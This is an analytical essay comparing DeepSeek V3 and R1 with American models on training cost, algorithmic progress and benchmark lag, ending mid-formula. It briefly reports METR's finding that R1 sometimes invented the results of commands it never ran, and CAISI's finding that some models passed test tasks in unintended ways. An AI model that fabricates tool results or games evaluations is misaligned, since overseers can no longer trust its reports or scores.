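Before a company trains a large model, it trains many small ones to find out what works. Lambert wrote on Interconnects that companies usually do thousands of runs with models of 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, and then a few larger ones. His team at the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle on the recipe for one release. He estimated that DeepSeek's experiments for V3 used two to four times the compute of the final run, which would add $11 million to $22 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

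SemiAnalysis produced a much larger number because it priced DeepSeek's entire stock of chips. Patel and colleagues estimated how many chips of each type DeepSeek could use, including about 50,000 from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. From these estimates they calculated costs of about $1.6 billion for servers and another $944 million to operate them. They were "confident" only that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in chips over its history.

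The $1.6 billion is best treated as a rough guess. The chip counts rest on what the firm "believes", and its detailed model is a paid product that most readers can't inspect. DeepSeek shares the chips with its parent, High-Flyer, which uses them for trading, and some of them serve DeepSeek's users. The firm's suspicion about R1 also looks wrong in hindsight, since 512 chips were enough. How many chips DeepSeek had, and of which types, is a separate dispute, but any error in that count would carry over into the cost estimate.

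Other well-known estimates also draw partly on SemiAnalysis. Amodei valued the reported 50,000 chips at about $1 billion, though he could not be certain the report was true. He took the mix of chips from SemiAnalysis. Lambert used a range of 20,000 to 50,000 chips, taking the upper figure from SemiAnalysis's Patel. He concluded that a year of operations cost DeepSeek closer to $500 million than to $5.5 million, with wide error bars. If DeepSeek's servers last four years and the $944 million covers the same period, the SemiAnalysis estimate comes to about $640 million a year, roughly in line with Lambert's. With only 20,000 chips, both estimates would fall by more than half.

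Better evidence comes from companies that have had to disclose their spending. Two Chinese AI developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and reported how much they had spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu compared those amounts with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind the companies' released models, and did the same for OpenAI's 2024 spending.

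| Company | Yearly R&D spending on compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The shares are approximate. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of a final run by dividing its estimated operations by an assumed chip speed and multiplying the resulting hours by an assumed hourly rental price. They varied both assumptions across thousands of simulated cases. The OpenAI figure also relies on press reports of documents for investors, which included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and on Epoch AI's guess about how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model's final runs, the share drops to about 12%. But even if the estimates are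 off by a lot, most of the money was spent on things other than the final runs.

If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, the $5.9 million for V3 and R1 would put its total spending on development computing at about $26 million using MiniMax's share, or $61 million using OpenAI's. These estimates are only an analogy, because the shares cover a company's whole output in a year, not the history of one model. They also exclude salaries. The V3 paper lists 139 technical authors, and Lambert thought the staff could easily cost more than $10 million a year.

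Running DeepSeek, with a large stock of chips available for any project, cost something like $500 million a year. Tens of millions of dollars is a reasonable guess for the cost of the work that led to V3 and R1. A newcomer that rents chips and already knows which methods work might spend less, though it would lack DeepSeek's experience with earlier models.

Copying a leader should reduce the number of experiments a follower needs, leaving a larger share of its compute for final runs. The companies' disclosures barely support this. MiniMax fits the prediction, at least if its video model is counted, but Z.ai devoted nearly the same share to experiments as OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that such companies still have to pay for experiments, even as knowledge spreads from the leaders. Data from three companies is weak evidence either way, but it does show that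 two followers each spent well over $100 million a year on research computing, more than twenty times DeepSeek's famous figure.

### Comparing like with like

Many reports in January 2025 set DeepSeek's $6 million against the billions that American companies were spending. That compares one training run with the budget of a whole company. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, made this point in written testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives. (He also told the committee that the figure left out the training after text prediction. For V3 this was a mistake, although a $10,000 one.)

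The clearest comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published its GPU-hours. Llama took 11 times as many as V3 to train, which would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour. The two companies' chips ran at almost the same speed, so the whole saving came from V3 needing less arithmetic, mostly because it uses fewer parameters per token. DeepSeek's 8-bit training at best made up for time lost elsewhere, since its chips were no faster overall than Meta's.

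But the comparison with Llama makes DeepSeek's advantage look larger, because Meta had chosen a dense design, which is simpler to train but much more expensive. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that training V3 took only about a third less computation per token than training Alibaba's Qwen 72B, which is also dense but smaller than Llama.

American companies with closed models publish much less. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in 2024, cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $40 million, it cost 3.6 to 7.2 times as much as V3. Amodei did not say how Anthropic had priced its chip time. As a competitor, he had some reason to make the gap look small, but Anthropic raises money by stressing how expensive AI is, so it has little reason to understate its own costs.

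Only outside estimates are available for OpenAI's models. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o's training compute between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 3 to 15 times V3's. It puts R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ and o1 at 4 × 10²⁵, but describes the o1 figure as speculative because it depends on the assumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added little compute.

| What is compared | DeepSeek | American company |
|---|---|---|
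| GPU-hours, final run | 2.8 million (V3) | 30.8 million (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Cost, final run | $5.6 million (V3) | about $62 million (Llama 3.1 405B); "a few $10M's" (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ (V3) | 1–5 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4o) |
| Company spending in a year | roughly $500 million | $6.8 billion on compute alone (OpenAI, 2024) |

In most of these rows, DeepSeek spent between a quarter and a fifteenth as much as the American company. The ratio of a thousand comes only from comparing DeepSeek's number in the second row with the American number in the last. Amodei understated the gap when he wrote that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American AI labs. He was comparing stocks of chips, and he guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many. Measured against OpenAI's yearly spending, the gap is more than tenfold.

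Prices are a poor substitute for these figures. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's. Epoch attributed most of this 27-fold difference to OpenAI's profit margin, and Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. They also noted that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1. R1's low price therefore does not show that only DeepSeek could make such models cheaply.

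### Amodei's calculation

A saving of four to seven times would be remarkable if costs normally stood still. They fall quickly, so the useful comparison is with what a competent developer should have achieved by December 2024. Amodei's argument can be written as a formula:

$$\text{expected saving} = r^{\,t} \times q$$

Here $r$ is the factor by which the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls each year, $t$ is the number of years between the two models, and $q$ is the further factor saved by building a less capable model. Amodei took $r = 4$ and $t = 1$. He also judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by about a factor of two in compute, meaning their makers could have reached V3's level for half the money, so $q = 2$. The result is 4 × 2 = 8, so a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier. Amodei called DeepSeek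 "on-trend at best".

The age difference between the models is the easiest input to correct, because Amodei himself estimated it at seven to ten months, not twelve. With that range, the expected saving is 4.5- to 6.3-fold. The actual saving relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 3.6- to 7.2-fold, using the reading of "a few $10M's" given above. His conclusion still holds, although "on-trend" fits better than "on-trend at best".

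His value for $q$ is harder to defend, because he offered no calculation for it. He called a factor of two "quite generous" to DeepSeek and pointed to Sonnet's lead in real-world coding. Someone who thinks V3 was as good as Sonnet would set $q$ to 1, which halves the expected saving to between 2.2 and 3.2 times and puts DeepSeek ahead of the trend. Evidence about costs can't settle this dispute about the models' quality.

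The choice of rival matters just as much. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B five months before V3. At the trend rate of fourfold a year, costs should have fallen by a factor of 1.8 in that time, but V3 was 11 times cheaper and, by most accounts, better. Amodei's comparison with Anthropic is more relevant to a claim about the frontier, because the trend describes what the most efficient developers can do, and Meta was not among them.

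### How fast costs really fall

Amodei's fourfold rate was a guess. In 2020, his former team at OpenAI had measured algorithmic progress alone at 1.68-fold a year, and he thought the pace had increased since. His number also includes cheaper hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates of about 1.3-fold a year for hardware and threefold for algorithms, which multiply to 3.9. The algorithmic rate alone is better for this comparison because hardware progress gave DeepSeek no advantage. It trained V3 on a restricted version of a chip that American companies had been using well before 2024.

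The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which fitted a statistical model to language models released between 2012 and 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached the same rate by tracking what companies charged to run open models of a given quality and dividing out the falling price of hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, compares these two estimates with Amodei's and notes how close they are. The three support each other less than their closeness suggests, because Ho's estimate concerns training, the one in *The Price of Progress* concerns running costs, and Amodei's includes hardware.

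Newer work on training mostly finds faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines the results of many tests into a single ability score for each model. In its central estimate, the score rises by 0.297 a year when training compute stays fixed, and by 0.168 whenever compute grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. A year of progress is therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by

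$$e^{\,0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher estimate, specifically for followers. For each level of ability, the author measured how quickly the least compute used to reach it fell among models released between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold decline for the following year, with an 80% chance of a value between 2 and 200. One reader of the LessWrong version objected that it overestimates the rate, but also thought that threefold is too low for a developer catching up.

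At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds progress of only about 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size are held constant. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as progress. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho argues that a large part of the measured progress comes from better data, which Gundlach's figure excludes by design. Data written by stronger models can greatly reduce the compute a follower needs, and the higher estimates count that reduction as progress. Gains on tests can also exceed gains in real use because developers tune their models to the tests.

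Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Companies rarely disclose their training compute, few tests remain useful for long, and his 2024 study assumed that all developers at a given date had equally good methods. One critic calculated that this assumption alone could have made the study's estimate up to nine times too high. Ho also notes that V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. At tenfold a year, V3's methods would have to be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, which is hard to believe because the two models have such similar designs.

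The table below applies several of these rates to V3. The middle columns show how much cheaper V3 should have been than an American model seven to ten months older, under each of the two views of its quality. The last column shows the time for the compute needed to reach a fixed level to fall to a tenth.

| Yearly fall in compute | Source | If V3 was equally good | If V3 was worse by a factor of two | Time for a tenfold fall |
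|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 1.3–1.5× | 2.6–3.0× | 4.9 years |
| 3× | *The Price of Progress* | 1.9–2.5× | 3.8–5.0× | 2.1 years |
| 4× | Amodei (includes hardware) | 2.2–3.2× | 4.5–6.3× | 1.7 years |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.8–4.5× | 5.7–8.9× | 1.3 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 3.8–6.8× | 7.7–13.6× | 1 year |
| 16× | MIRI (median) | 5.0–10.1× | 10.1–20.2× | 10 months |

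The actual saving relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 3.6 to 7.2 times, in the middle of this table. If costs fall threefold a year, DeepSeek did somewhat better than expected if V3 was as good as Sonnet, and about as well as expected if it was not. If they fall tenfold or more, it did no better than the trend and perhaps much worse. Even the assumptions most favorable to DeepSeek (Gundlach's low rate, equal quality and a high price for Sonnet) put it ahead of the trend by a factor of five or six, far below the factor of a hundred or a thousand that investors seem to have imagined.

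The last column matters more for how long a lead lasts. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute must wait for better methods to make up the difference, which would take between ten months and almost five years at the published rates. Until researchers narrow this range, nobody can derive a lag from a difference in budgets. The rates may also differ between companies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of data. Both save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. If later improvements work the same way, a company with few chips gains less from each new method than the leader does, and its wait will be longer than the average rate implies. However, the evidence comes from experiments far smaller than V3's training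 run, and V3's own savings did not require a budget like Meta's.

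## How close V3 and R1 came to American models in tests

Amodei's cost calculation assumed that V3 was worse than the leading American models by a factor of two in compute. Test scores are the main evidence on whether he was right and how many months DeepSeek was behind. The lag varies greatly with the kind of work. In competition mathematics, R1 matched a model that OpenAI had released less than seven weeks earlier. At machine learning research, it was only about as good as a model from eight months earlier.

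### V3 against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares V3 with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek ran the tests on all three models itself. The Codeforces row gives the percentage of human competitors that each model beat, and the other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Subject | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 |
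|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.5 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of facts | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 74.6 | 78.3 | 90.2 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests | 23.6 | 20.3 | 51.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 |

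V3 was far ahead in mathematics and contest programming. DeepSeek attributes much of this lead to reasoning examples from its internal R1-series model, so V3 already benefited somewhat from the method that produced R1.

V3 was weakest at recalling facts. DeepSeek attributes this to devoting more of the training text to Chinese knowledge. V3 did lead on a Chinese version of SimpleQA, scoring 64.8 against 59.3 for GPT-4o and 51.3 for Sonnet.

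V3 also trailed Sonnet by almost nine points on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix a reported bug in an open-source program so that the project's tests pass. This fits Amodei's remark that Sonnet was much better at real-world coding. But V3 beat Sonnet by 49.6 to 45.3 on Aider-Polyglot, which tests code editing in several programming languages.

V3 beat the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on most tests but had mixed results against Sonnet. The GPT-4o result shows only that V3 had passed a model more than seven months old. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o in August and November 2024, and DeepSeek used those newer versions elsewhere in the same report.

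### R1 against o1

The comparison that made R1 famous was with o1, OpenAI's full reasoning model. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores for R1 and the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024:

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 2061 | 2029 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| GPQA | 75.7 | 71.5 |
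| MMLU | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA | 47.0 | 30.1 |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China, so the two companies may have used different prompts and settings. Small differences therefore mean little. The AIME has only 30 questions a year, so R1's lead of 0.6 points equals less than a fifth of a question.

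R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and contest programming. A program can check answers in these fields, so DeepSeek could apply reinforcement learning on a large scale. That training raised the score on AIME, a mathematics exam, from V3's 39.2 to 79.8. The score on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose only from 24.9 to 30.1, presumably because practice at reasoning teaches a model few new facts. R1 scored 17 points lower than o1 on SimpleQA.

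The tie on SWE-bench Verified is less impressive because the October version of Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, scored higher than both. DeepSeek says it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing each attempted repair takes a long time and slows training.

R1 also did well on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. On 24 January 2025, it shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model in the ranking that adjusts for the style of answers. These votes mostly reflect short conversations and are weak evidence about long or difficult work.

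### Whether DeepSeek's models had seen the questions

Questions from published tests can end up in a model's training text and inflate its scores. DeepSeek deleted texts that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or solution, removing about six million in mathematics alone. It acknowledges that this method misses paraphrased questions, so the training text may still include reworded questions from tests published before 2024.

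Newer exams avoid most of this problem. Students sat the 2025 AIME after R1's release. On one 15-question paper from that exam, R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers and o1 averaged 12.0, compared with 3.3 for V3 and 2.0 for GPT-4o. R1 could therefore solve maths problems it had not seen before, nearly as well as o1.

METR, an American non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, suspected that V3's GPQA score might be inflated because the model had memorised the public questions. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports tests of V3, GPT-4o and Sonnet on the original questions, on versions paraphrased by o1, and on 18 questions that GPQA's creators had never published. If V3 had memorised the public questions, it should have done worse on the other two sets. It scored about the same on the paraphrased questions and about 10% better on the unpublished ones, where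 it remained comparable to Sonnet. The unpublished set was small, so each question was worth more than five percentage points, and METR checked only GPQA. Still, the result makes it unlikely that memorisation explains V3's high scores.

### From scores to months

The table shows how much the lag depends on the choice of American model and starting date.

| DeepSeek model | American model | Counted from | Interval |
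|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | o1-preview | Release, 12 September 2024 | 130 days |
| R1 | o1 | Release, 5 December 2024 | 46 days |
| R1 | o1, version in DeepSeek's comparison | Release, 17 December 2024 | 34 days |
| V3 | GPT-4o, first version | Release, 13 May 2024 | 227 days |
| V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | Release, 20 June 2024 | 189 days |
| V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | Release, 22 October 2024 | 65 days |
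| V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training (Amodei's estimate) | 7–10 months |

R1 matched the full o1 in mathematics, so the shortest defensible figure for its lag is 46 days. But OpenAI had already published scores for an early version of the full model on 12 September, when it released only the preview. Counting from that announcement gives 130 days, which better measures how long DeepSeek had to respond after learning that the method worked. Neither figure measures how long DeepSeek took to build R1, since its researchers may have started before September, and the company had a working internal version before it released V3.

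Amodei put the gap between Sonnet and V3 at seven to ten months, counting from when each was trained. Writing in late January 2025, he said that Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, that is, between late January and late April 2024. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024.

The lag is shorter when measured between release dates, at about six months from the first version of Sonnet to V3. By Amodei's dates, Anthropic released Sonnet two to five months after training it, whereas DeepSeek released V3 within weeks. Release dates are what matter to users, but they understate how much later a follower developed the same ability if it releases its models sooner after training.

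A critic on the model-sharing site Hugging Face objected in *Anthropic CEO* that Amodei had used two versions of Sonnet. Amodei dated the lag from the June version, but the version clearly better at coding was the October update. The objection is fair, but V3 still lagged behind the October version in software engineering, and that version was then two months old. If V3 was only as good as the June version, as METR found on its own tasks, the lag by release date was about six months.

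### How long a task the models could complete

Most of the tests above consist of short, self-contained questions. METR instead gives a model a computer and a task such as fixing a program, training a small AI model or breaking into a test website. The model must choose commands, read the results and correct its mistakes. METR pays human experts to do the tasks and measures difficulty by how long they take. It keeps most of the tasks private so developers can't train on them.

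For each model, METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to $t$, the time an expert needs:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \log_2 t)}}$$

The values of $a$ and $b$ come from the model's successes and failures. The time horizon, $t = 2^{a/b}$, is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. A horizon of 30 minutes means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert half an hour, though the model may be faster or slower.

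In its most complete study of DeepSeek, from June 2025, METR ran each model eight times on 131 tasks and added a set of very short tasks. The table places each DeepSeek model between two American models that METR had measured, one no better and one better. The leader must have reached DeepSeek's level between those two releases, which gives a range for the lag.

| DeepSeek model | Time horizon (uncertainty) | American model at or below this level | American model above it | Lag in months |
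|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 18 min (9–35) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June (18 min) | o1-preview (22 min) | 3.5–6.2 |
| R1 | 27 min (14–51) | o1-preview (22 min) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October (29 min) | 3.0–4.3 |
| V3-0324 | 23 min (11–42) | o1-preview (22 min) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October (29 min) | 5.0–6.3 |
| R1-0528 | 31 min (13–64) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October (29 min) | o1 (39 min) | 5.7–7.2 |

On these tasks R1 did not match the full o1, whose horizon was almost 50% longer. R1's horizon fell between those of two models from September and October 2024, so its lag was three to four months instead of 46 days.

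R1's horizon is very uncertain, with an interval from 14 to 51 minutes. The best American horizon that METR measured rose tenfold between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, doubling about every 3.3 months. At that rate, R1's interval covers nearly two doublings, or about six months of American progress. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the horizons themselves, because every model faced largely the same tasks, and an unrepresentative selection of tasks would shift all the horizons together. When METR (2026) revised its tasks and testing software, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new values fell within the old intervals.

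METR's earlier reports used a different set of tasks and found longer horizons but a similar ranking. V3 was level with the June version of Sonnet, and R1 was slightly above o1-preview and well below the October version of Sonnet. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) also found that R1's horizon was only 35 minutes, compared with 33 for V3, although R1 was far better at mathematics and contest programming. R1 sometimes invented the result of a command it had never run, and seldom recovered after an error.

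R1 did worst on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems such as making a training program run faster. Given 16 hours per problem, it performed like a human expert at the 28th percentile. That was about the level of V3 and GPT-4o, but far below o1 and the October version of Sonnet. GPT-4o came out eight months before R1.

These results may understate what the models could do. For the June study, METR spent about one working day per model adapting its software, less than it had spent on some earlier models. It also used different software for some of the American models. METR speculated that basic training in using tools could significantly improve both V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released R1 without that training, so the scores are a reasonable guide to the model that people could download.

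### The US government's tests of September 2025

A second organisation, the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 on 30 September 2025. It tested them on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance, and compared them with four American models, including GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. The evaluation also covered security and censorship, which affect whether people should use the models but not how far behind they were.

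CAISI later published scores for individual tests. The table shows seven of them, with each model's 2025 release month in the heading.

| Test | R1 (Jan) | R1-0528 (May) | V3.1 (Aug) | Opus 4 (May) | GPT-5 (Aug) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 82.2 | 91.8 |
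| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 66.7 | 91.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 |

CAISI concluded that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every test, and that the gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved "over 20% more tasks". On SWE-bench Verified, that percentage is relative. Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks than V3.1, a difference of 12 percentage points. In hacking, the gap was about 30 percentage points.

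Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said when announcing the results that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". The scores support this for hacking but not for mathematics or science, where V3.1 beat Opus 4, a leading American model released three months earlier. V3.1 was within eight points of GPT-5 on GPQA and within six on one mathematics test. DeepSeek's lag behind Anthropic was therefore less than three months in some subjects and more in others. CAISI tested too few American models to estimate the lag more precisely.

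R1 scored 25.4 on SWE-bench Verified in CAISI's evaluation, about half the 49.2 that DeepSeek had reported. DeepSeek used Agentless, a fixed procedure that directs the model to the faulty code and then prompts it for a repair. CAISI's agents had to choose their own steps, which suited R1 badly. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this test are often lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, software and token limits. Both scores are valid, but comparing R1's score from one set-up with an American model's score from the other would misrepresent the gap between the models.

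The hacking results are less certain because they rest on few tasks. CAISI used 40 tasks for Cybench and 15 for CVE-Bench, compared with 498 for SWE-bench Verified. CAISI also later found that some models, mostly American, had passed a few tasks in unintended ways. This could affect scores on a test as small as CVE-Bench, but it is unlikely to explain gaps of 30 points on two separate tests.

### Why several companies drew level at once

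According to METR's measurements, R1 was closer to the frontier in January 2025 than V3 had been earlier or R1-0528 was later. Amodei's explanation was that gains from the new training method still cost little, which he called a temporary "crossover point".

Suppose each tenfold increase in spending on reinforcement learning improves a model by the same amount. If the leader has spent only $1 million, a company with a good base model and a tenth of the leader's budget can also afford to spend $1 million and catch up. Once the leader spends $100 million, a follower that can afford only $10 million is behind by one of those improvements. Amodei therefore expected the period in which several companies could make good reasoning models to end quickly, as everyone spent more.

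R1's low training cost and Google's earlier release of a reasoning model both fit the first part of this account. Amodei's prediction that the gap would reopen is a stronger test, because he made it in advance.

METR's results support that prediction. In January 2025, the longest horizon it had measured for an American model was o1's 39 minutes, 1.5 times R1's. By the end of May, it was o3's 92 minutes, three times R1-0528's. The change is larger if METR requires success on 80% of tasks instead of half. By that measure, o1's horizon was 6.0 minutes, 1.4 times R1's 4.3 minutes, while o3's was 20.4 minutes, more than five times R1-0528's 3.8 minutes.

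The mathematics results give less support to Amodei's prediction. DeepSeek had been roughly level with o1 in January, but it was behind GPT-5 on CAISI's mathematics tests. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, soon closed most of that gap with Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, three months after GPT-5. In CAISI's tests, it scored 93.1 on SMT 2025, slightly above GPT-5, and 84.3 on OTIS-AIME 2025, below GPT-5's 91.9. On Cybench it scored 40.0, the same as V3.1, compared with 73.5 for GPT-5. Several companies could therefore still make good reasoning models at the end of 2025, contrary to the literal wording of Amodei's prediction, but they couldn't match the leaders on long tasks that require using a computer.

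Spending may not be the only reason for that difference. DeepSeek had barely trained R1 on software engineering, and said in its paper that it would do more in later versions. By August, V3.1 had more than doubled R1's score on CAISI's version of SWE-bench Verified, so part of R1's weakness probably came from what DeepSeek had chosen to train first. The American companies may also have gained their lead on long tasks by training for them earlier, not just by using more chips. The tests can't separate the effects of these training choices from the effects of spending.

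In December 2025, DeepSeek claimed that V3.2 had reached GPT-5's level. If correct, this would put the lag at just under four months and suggest that the gap had narrowed again. But DeepSeek chose the tests behind this claim, and CAISI later found that the choice of tests mattered a lot for V4, which looked about two months behind on DeepSeek's tests and about eight months behind on CAISI's.

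## How the gap between Chinese and American models moved from 2023 to 2026

By the longest-running public measure, R1 brought Chinese models about as close to the American frontier as they came at any time from 2023 to mid-2026. The lag grew again during 2025 and shrank somewhat in 2026. Estimates of the 2026 lag range from a few weeks to nine months, mostly because different organisations measured different things.

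### Epoch AI's series

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its statistical method assumes that each model has a single level of ability, and that each test has a difficulty (the ability needed to score 50%) and a slope (how steeply scores rise with ability). It then finds the values that best fit all the observed scores at once. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers this index to a weighted average because it depends less on weights chosen by hand and can compare models that weren't all run on the same tests. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch set it by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

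Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months up to December 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Epoch measured the lag for each day by taking the best Chinese model released by then and finding the last time the leading American model was no better. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal and ignored the first model from each country, because neither was really at the frontier.

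The same data also show how long each American record stood before a Chinese model beat it. The table below gives these times, based on the scores and release dates that Epoch AI published in September 2026. It leaves out the one-point allowance, so even a tiny lead counts.

| American record | ECI | Released | First Chinese model above it | Months until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128.8 | May 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 4.2 |
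| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | June 2024 | V3 (DeepSeek) | 6.2 |
| o1-mini | 136.6 | September 2024 | R1 (DeepSeek) | 4.3 |
| o1 | 142.7 | December 2024 | Qwen3 Thinking (Alibaba) | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | March 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking (Alibaba) | 3.8 |
| o3 | 147.1 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | 147.5 | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 8.0 |
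| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | October 2025 | GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | December 2025 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | February 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 5.3 |

These twelve records stood for 6.3 months on average. The long lag of the GPT-4 era ended before DeepSeek became famous. Alibaba passed GPT-4o in September 2024, three months before V3. R1 then passed o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first two reasoning models, after 4.3 months. But no Chinese model passed the full o1 until July 2025, and it took more than nine months for one to pass o3. This agrees with METR's finding that the gap reopened in the spring of 2025, as Amodei had predicted. In 2026 the records fell somewhat faster again.

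The scores are less precise than their decimals imply. Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking passed Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 0.1 points, which explains the unusually short lag in that row. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and the American frontier took about four months to rise by five points. A difference of a month or two between rows therefore means little, though the difference between R1's four months and the nine months for o3 is probably real.

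DeepSeek appears in only two rows. Its V3.2, from December 2025, scored 146.5, slightly below o3, which was then seven and a half months old. V4 Pro, the larger version of V4, scored 149.2 in April 2026, slightly below GPT-5, which was eight and a half months old. Four days earlier, Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.0. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, observed that the gap among Chinese companies had become much narrower than the gap between China and the United States. In January 2025, DeepSeek's lag was the same as China's. By 2026, China's lag was measured using the best model from several competing companies, and DeepSeek was usually further behind.

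### CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro

In 2025, CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, compared V3.1 with too few American models to calculate a precise lag. For its evaluation of V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, it could estimate the lag using a trend based on 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier.

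The calculation uses item response theory, a method that researchers developed to grade exams in which the questions differ in difficulty. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as a question. The probability that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

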